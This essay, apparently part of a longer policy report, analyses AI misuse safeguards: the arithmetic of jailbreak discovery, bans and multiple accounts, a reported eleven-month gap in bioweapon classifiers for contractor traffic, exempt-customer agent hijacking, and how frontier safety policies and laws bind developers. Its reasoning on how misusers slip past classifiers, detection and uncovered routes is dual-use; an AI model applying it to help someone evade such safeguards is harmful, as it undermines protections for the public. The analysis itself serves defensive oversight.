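Suppose a universal jailbreak takes H hours to find and works for L days before the developer repairs it. Someone who needs D days of help must find about D/L of them, which takes him

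H × D/L

hours. If H is 40, L is 7 and the project needs 56 days, he has to find eight jailbreaks, which takes 320 hours. If the developer needs 28 days for each repair, he has to find only two, in 80 hours. Repairing four times as fast therefore does as much good as making jailbreaks four times as hard to find.

The formula assumes that every jailbreak is as hard to find as the last. If the misuser learns enough from each to find the next in half the time, he spends 40 hours on the first, 20 on the second and 10 on the third, and his total never reaches 80 however many repairs the developer makes. Rapid repair works well only if it fixes the underlying weakness and not just the reported prompt.

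Detection also matters more in a long project. If each day of misuse carries an independent 5% chance of a ban, a misuser has a 95% chance of avoiding a ban for one day but less than a 5% chance of avoiding one for 60 days. But a ban doesn't necessarily end the project. If he can open another account and continue where he left off, he should expect about three bans in 60 days of work, so he needs about four accounts. The man who produced fake news in Bangladesh had 29. Bans stop a persistent misuser only if he can't come back, or if they lead to worse consequences for him than losing an account.

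The developer also has to keep records to notice a pattern. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to ai.rud.is, because requests that look harmless one at a time can add up to a hacking campaign or a weapons project. It had to look across many requests to catch several attackers who were using customers' hijacked accounts. Customers who had chosen to have none of their data kept now stand to lose that option. Thirty days covers only about half of an eight-week project, so investigators will lose the earliest records unless they become suspicious early.

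The weakest assumption may be that the misuser needs weeks of help. Anthropic argues that a single conversation is unlikely to help anyone much because its models have poor strategic judgement. thezvi agrees that long use is more dangerous, but points out that a misuser may be stuck on one particular problem, which a single exchange could solve. He would then need specific knowledge rather than strategy. If one misuser in twenty is in this position, a developer that catches everyone within a day will still be too late to stop that one. He may also have done the rest of the work with a less capable, unmonitored model.

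Early detection gives the developer a chance to investigate the person as well as the request. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. The applicant could have written the application without Claude, so the refusal was probably a small obstacle. Detecting the request was more valuable, because Anthropic could then look at what else the same user had asked.

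### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic received no such warnings about one large group of users between May 2025 and April 2026. These users were contractors, supplied by outside vendors, who talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training. For those eleven months, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons didn't run on any of their traffic. The Next Web reports that a flag intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw what the classifiers would have caught.

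Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. The Next Web, ai.rud.is and thezvi all report its totals as roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic now acknowledges that many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less capable of the attackers it worries about. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic also thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, whose job is to attack the model by asking for dangerous things.

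In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic had rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It counted the classifiers, tested through bug bounties, among its main protections but hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. In August it changed the February rating to "low".

After finding the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap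 was very unlikely to have increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is probably right, since very few people want a biological weapon and the contractors were there to do paid work. But the review couldn't rule out misuse. Staff relied on Sonnet 5 to choose which transcripts to read, so they would have missed any misuse it didn't flag. According to ai.rud.is, the material consisted of retained transcripts, so the review would also have missed any conversation Anthropic hadn't kept.

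Misuse would have been especially hard to detect in the red-teaming transcripts, because a malicious contractor would have looked most normal among people who were paid to ask for dangerous things. If ten of the 378 transcripts had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Even a reader who opened one of the ten might not have been able to tell it from an exercise.

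Short conversations aren't very reassuring either. There were about 2,660 exchanges per person on average, so a contractor could have spread a long project over many conversations. To rule that out, reviewers would have to read each person's conversations as a series, and even then they couldn't learn what the person did with the answers.

In January 2026, while this traffic was running without classifiers, Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. The testers had measured how well the classifiers worked where they were switched on, but a contractor sending this traffic didn't need a jailbreak. thezvi now thinks that if somebody claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover.

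A small gap in coverage can outweigh a large difference in design. Suppose A's safeguards fail for one misuser in 100, but 5% of misusers find a route on which the safeguards aren't running. In total, nearly 6% get through. B's safeguards cover every route and fail for three in 100, so 3% get through. A would win any comparison of the two designs, but it lets through about twice as many misusers. Halving A's failure rate to one in 200 would reduce its total only to about 5.5%.

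Anthropic deliberately leaves a gap in its safeguards by exempting certain customers from its classifiers, after checking them by hand, because the classifiers would otherwise block their legitimate work. It has considered whether somebody could hijack an exempt customer's AI agent and use it for weapons work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thinks this is extremely unlikely, because if hijacking agents were practical, thieves would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and nobody seems to have managed that. This is decent evidence that thieves lack a method they can use repeatedly, but someone with one question for an unguarded model needs a hijack to work only once.

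Someone judging a developer's safeguards should therefore ask for a list of every route to its models, including those for contractors, staff and exempt customers, and for evidence that the safeguards run on each. A simple daily test would be to send a harmless message through every route, with the classifiers set to flag it, and check that each flag arrives. If Anthropic had run this test from May 2025, it would have found its gap almost immediately.

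Anthropic wrote that finding the gap made it think similar problems were more likely. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside review of the Risk Report but hasn't done so. The Next Web found that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's coverage was worse than its competitors'.

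## What company policies and laws require

The leading developers publish safety policies, and outsiders can hold them to the promises in those policies even without being able to inspect their defences. The promises differ in how they depend on other developers' behaviour. An absolute promise stays the same whatever other developers do, a relative promise becomes stricter or looser as their standards do, and a conditional promise applies only if they act in a certain way.

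### Reading a policy clause by clause

One policy can contain all of these, so each clause needs its own label. A clause's subject and verb matter as much as the standard it sets. "We will" binds the company, while "we expect" only states what it hopes will happen and "a frontier developer should" doesn't bind anyone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. It took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2.

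| Clause in version 3.4 | Label | What to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Absolute | It holds whatever rivals do, but only against the attackers that ASL-3 covers |
| Developers should have roughly SL4 security once AI can dramatically speed up research | Absolute | It is advice, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone |
| Anthropic broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk | Relative | It is an expectation, and a leader can still be insecure |
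| Anthropic will delay a dangerous model if it is clearly ahead of everyone | Conditional | The duty ends when the lead does |
| Anthropic will match its closest competitors if all of them have contained catastrophic risk | Conditional and relative | One careless competitor cancels it |
| Anthropic will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk | Absolute | It is a duty to disclose the risk, not to reduce it |

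Statements outside a policy also need to be classed as relative or absolute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes AI can be built safely, and that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This promise is absolute because it doesn't depend on competitors, but he gave no test for when it would apply.

### From stopping by default to continuing by default

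Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would need. As the research centre GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set strict requirements for keeping risks "below acceptable levels". If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic could not yet provide, and no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would delete the model's weights. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic meant to withstand theft by states.

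A footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) moved this idea from a footnote to the introduction, which describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore split the policy into plans it expects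 to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations it "cannot commit to following" alone.

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy was to stop unless it could point to a reckless competitor. The policy now reverses the burden of proof, so Anthropic will continue unless it has clear evidence that nobody is close behind, or strong evidence that everybody close behind is careful. Evidence about competitors is usually poor, and under the new policy poor evidence no longer leads to a pause. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

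Anthropic kept one protection against gradual slippage, a baseline fixed in 2023. In 2025 it judged whether a model helped amateurs make weapons by comparing it with the online resources of 2023, not with competitors' latest models. Version 3.4 of its policy has a similar baseline for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist whom a team would have had to recruit if the best AI models were still those of 2023. There are perhaps a few hundred such specialists. A competitor's release therefore can't move a model back below the threshold, and can affect only what Anthropic does once a model has crossed it.

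### When competitors' behaviour binds Anthropic

An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets out three situations in which the company has extra duties. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
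| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Reduce risk at least as much as they do, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the case people worry about most. This holds even if another competitor is exemplary. For example, if OpenAI reached SL4 while a third developer with an equally capable model stayed at SL2, Anthropic would not have to match OpenAI before going ahead, because not every competitor would be safe. It would only have to try to copy whichever of OpenAI's measures were practical.

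Uncertainty about rivals' protections further weakens the duty to match. Suppose three developers all have good protections, and each has an independent 80% chance of being convinced by each rival's evidence. A given developer is then convinced about both rivals 64% of the time, and all three are convinced about one another only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If better evidence raised the 80% to 95%, the last figure would be 74%. Like Kunreuther and Heal's airlines, the developers could all be willing to match each other and still fail to do so. Putting independent evaluators inside every company, as Amodei proposes, might therefore do more to make conditional promises work than stricter wording would.

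Anthropic can go ahead with a dangerous model on the ground that other models are just as dangerous. But in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, it must say when it thinks its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors', how that affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

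Normally only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to continue, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This makes marginal risk harder to use as an excuse, though Anthropic decides whether the role is major. A regulator could also use such a report, because Anthropic would be publicly stating that the industry as a whole was failing an absolute standard.

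### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic has already met the threshold that matters most for weight security. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced this on November 10 in a filing for its stock market listing.

A company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic doesn't think is close. The other is to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with further acceleration likely. Double the pace means two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year.

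Anthropic based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, didn't seem to have met the threshold. That is compatible with the decision, because the earlier statement was about only one model.

The timing is still disputed. In August Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner recounts that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Outsiders can't settle the question, because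 Anthropic kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment.

Anthropic had also changed the definition several times. In 2025 it compared progress with the average from 2018 to 2024. It now uses whichever is faster, the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. In July Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but progress only holds steady because other sources of progress are slowing down. thezvi objects in general to companies rewriting thresholds as they approach them, and thinks they should sometimes honour one even when they believe the case shouldn't count. That is a fair objection, but Anthropic didn't use these changes to avoid the threshold, since it declared the threshold met on the basis of expectations when it could have waited for measurements.

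Under version 2.2 a model past the equivalent threshold would have needed security against states. The table shows what version 3.4 contains instead.

| Danger | What Anthropic recommends for every developer | What Anthropic itself plans |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A strong argument that even groups backed by leading states won't become much more dangerous, which probably means about SL4 | Complete ambitious research projects on security |
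| Insiders | Even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers can't use the models to help cause a catastrophe | Record all critical development work and have AI search the records for threats |
| Misuse | Even well-resourced groups are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably | Find jailbreaks better than all its bounty participants combined |

The last column contains no security levels. Anthropic could finish every research project on its list and still be at SL3, roughly where outside reviewers put it in December. The company has reached the point at which it recommends a level of security that it doesn't have and hasn't promised to reach by any date.

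Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the jailbreak goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system. Anthropic compared the system with its bounties on biological weapons between April and September. This adds to the evidence about its internal testing, but the comparison is with bounty participants, and states can devote far larger teams to the same job.

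Even the SL4 recommendation depends partly on who the potential attackers are. Anthropic would set the level by the strongest plausible attackers who aren't under a credible safety regime, and developers under the same regime wouldn't have to guard against theft by each other. A treaty that actually bound both American and Chinese developers could therefore lower the level of security each needs.

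When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications" and didn't say which part of the appendix applied. It probably isn't far enough ahead to have the duties of a leader, since OpenAI's models have been close to its own all year. The duty to match safe competitors doesn't seem to apply either. The same reviewers estimate that OpenAI is also at about SL3, so OpenAI would struggle to show that a state couldn't steal its weights. That leaves only the duty to copy affordable improvements, which doesn't require a delay.

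(Anthropic might also argue that the appendix doesn't apply yet, because "highly capable" describes a model and no current model has met the threshold. But the leader's duties also cover models that it will develop "imminently", so this argument wouldn't last long.)

Anthropic chose to delay the main training of its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on November 30, and Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) gives its length as at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

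In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström called the 14-day wait inadequate. He imagined that six more generations of Claude would take AI to a critical level, in which case the waits would add 84 days. Anthropic calls the measure a small first step and an experiment.

Neither measure protects the weights. A state that stole a new model on the day Anthropic finished training it could use it for AI research two weeks before Anthropic did, or up to three months before under the law that Amodei proposes. Delays are worth much less if a thief who doesn't observe them can take the model, so the reasons for pacing are also reasons for SL4 security.

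The next Risk Report should come out by February 2027. It ought to show whether Anthropic thinks the absolute risk is high, and whether its board and the Trust had to approve a decision to continue because of what competitors were doing. If the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic removes important information from the public version, the report must get a full outside review.

### What other developers promise

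Anthropic isn't the only developer whose promises depend on its competitors. Companies revise these policies often, so the dates matter.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most explicit clause, which says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements for a type of danger if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

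Staying more protective than a careless competitor is easy. If OpenAI's safeguards failed for 5% of misusers and the competitor's for 50%, OpenAI could let its own failure rate rise to 40% and still meet that condition. The limit on overall risk is a more serious constraint, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it. The public announcement would still give outsiders something to challenge.

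The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. Anthropic recommends SL4 for dramatic acceleration alone. Google treats such measures as recommendations to the whole industry, and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. It reasons that securing one company's weights does society little good if a thief can steal equally dangerous ones from another. This reasoning holds when several developers have similar models, but not when one is clearly ahead.

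Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 defined danger relative to other models. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and whose risk it couldn't reduce. If another company's model made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model would no longer be unique, so the requirement could lapse without any change to the framework. Meta also limited its security measures for such a model to what was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which could rule out most of SL4.

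xAI chose a number. In August 2025 it set a limit of one answer in 20 to requests in restricted areas. The limit doesn't move with its competitors' standards, and an outsider could in principle check it. But like any score on fixed requests, it is weak evidence about a persistent misuser.

### The dispute over conditional promises

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026). He argued that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The 2025 footnote supports his account. He also acknowledged that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself not to change course.

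Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, took the other side in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He complained that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He describes Karnofsky as believing that specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust. A promise to stop is worth having because it still binds when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and competition is the most predictable of those reasons. Anyone who joined or supported Anthropic because of the original promise has a reasonable complaint, regardless of the footnote.

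But a commitment that a company would abandon under pressure isn't worth much either, and it can do harm if regulators rely on it. A company that must stop whenever it finds an unacceptable risk has a strong incentive not to find one. If it can disclose a high risk and continue, its staff have less reason to understate the risk. That is an advantage of the new policy if somebody acts on the disclosures.

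Whether a lone pause reduces the total risk depends largely on how it affects other developers. Suppose Anthropic's work carries a 4% risk of catastrophe and a competitor's carries 6%, for a total of about 10%. If Anthropic paused and careful people had less influence over the field as a result, the competitor's risk might rise. The total would still fall if the competitor's risk rose to 8%, but it would increase if that risk rose to 11%. Anthropic has argued that the second case is likely enough to plan for, but the policy contains no estimate of how much riskier its competitors would become.

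Amodei answers that Anthropic does more good by taking part. In his "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice, recruits people who care about it, and asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the field, and that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this last point to argue that if Anthropic could raise standards from second place, it needn't push the frontier. He also considers the "top" it is racing towards woefully inadequate.

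The argument for conditional promises is stronger for pausing than for security. A developer that stops training gives up its position to whoever continues, whereas one that moves to SL4 slows down but keeps competing. Better security also makes it harder for a careless competitor to catch up by theft. So someone who accepts Anthropic's reasons for not promising to pause unilaterally could still insist on an unconditional commitment to reach SL4 by a set date.

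### Whether the law sets a common floor

A law could make developers act together if they won't act alone. GovAI notes that company policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for the main laws on frontier AI in California, New York and the European Union. The laws therefore have some of the same weaknesses as the policies.

The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. This is the right form for an absolute standard because it specifies the attacker. But signatories choose how far beyond the minimum to go, and the Code doesn't specify how skilled the insiders are, which is also where Anthropic's ASL-3 is weakest. An earlier draft called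 for at least RAND's SL3, but the final text doesn't include any RAND level.

The Code allows some comparisons with other models. A developer doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would have no reason to steal it. A developer can also do less testing if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. The developer must know enough about the earlier model to show this, so in practice it will mostly have to compare against one of its own. Neither rule lets a company weaken its security on the grounds that a competitor protects an equally capable closed model poorly.

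Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that its protection is adequate.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum security level, so a company that promises SL4 and delivers SL3 may violate it, while a less secure company that promised only SL2 complies. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also choose which promises to make legally enforceable. Anthropic, for example, keeps its compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy isn't automatically a breach of the law.

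SB 53 is stricter about which sources a developer can compare its model to. It excludes harm from information that people could already find in much the same form outside an AI model, such as in a textbook. A developer can't exclude a harm just because a competitor's chatbot already gives the same information.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The governor signed it after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, though, compared with 15 days in California. The act doesn't set a minimum level of security for model weights either.

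A minimum security standard also has to cover every developer with a model worth stealing. California's main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year. In a June proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) suggested a threshold of a tenth as many operations, combined with either $500 million in revenue from AI or $1 billion a year in research spending. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory that has built a powerful model but sells little. Such a laboratory could be the easiest target for a thief who will accept any good model.

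Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with every regulation. This matches Varian's remedy for weakest-link problems. But a court would still need a standard of care, and at present it would have to draw that mostly from the companies' own policies.

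### How other industries enforce security

American nuclear regulators use an absolute standard. They define a "design basis threat", the attackers that a power plant must be able to defeat, and keep the details secret. They stage mock attacks on each plant at least every three years. A plant that loses to the mock attackers fails, even if it does better than every other plant. Operators don't have to defend against an enemy state, because the rules leave that to the government.

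AI developers could have the same division of labour, with companies responsible for security up to SL3 and the government sharing the work beyond it. But armies don't deter states from stealing model weights, because that is ordinary espionage and not an act of war like attacking a power plant. The government would therefore have to help inside the company's own buildings and networks, with the company's permission.

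AI developers now mostly vouch for their own security, as the US Defense Department long let its contractors do. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently applying required security controls, and the department has since begun to phase in outside certification for sensitive work.

A law's effect also depends on the size of its penalties. In 2019 the body that oversees the North American power grid fined one utility $10 million for 127 security violations. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. If reaching SL4 costs a developer $200 million, it won't spend that much to avoid a $1 million fine, even if the fine is certain. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion, so a one-in-six chance of paying the maximum would justify spending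 the $200 million, but only if the company knows what security counts as adequate.

Companies can enforce security standards through contracts, without new legislation. Card companies require shops to follow a common security standard, and a shop that ignores it can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Cloud companies and chip makers have similar power over AI developers, who all need computers, and could supply the largest clusters only to customers who pass an outside security test. But some cloud companies build competing models or own stakes in the developers they supply, so an independent body would have to write and run the test.
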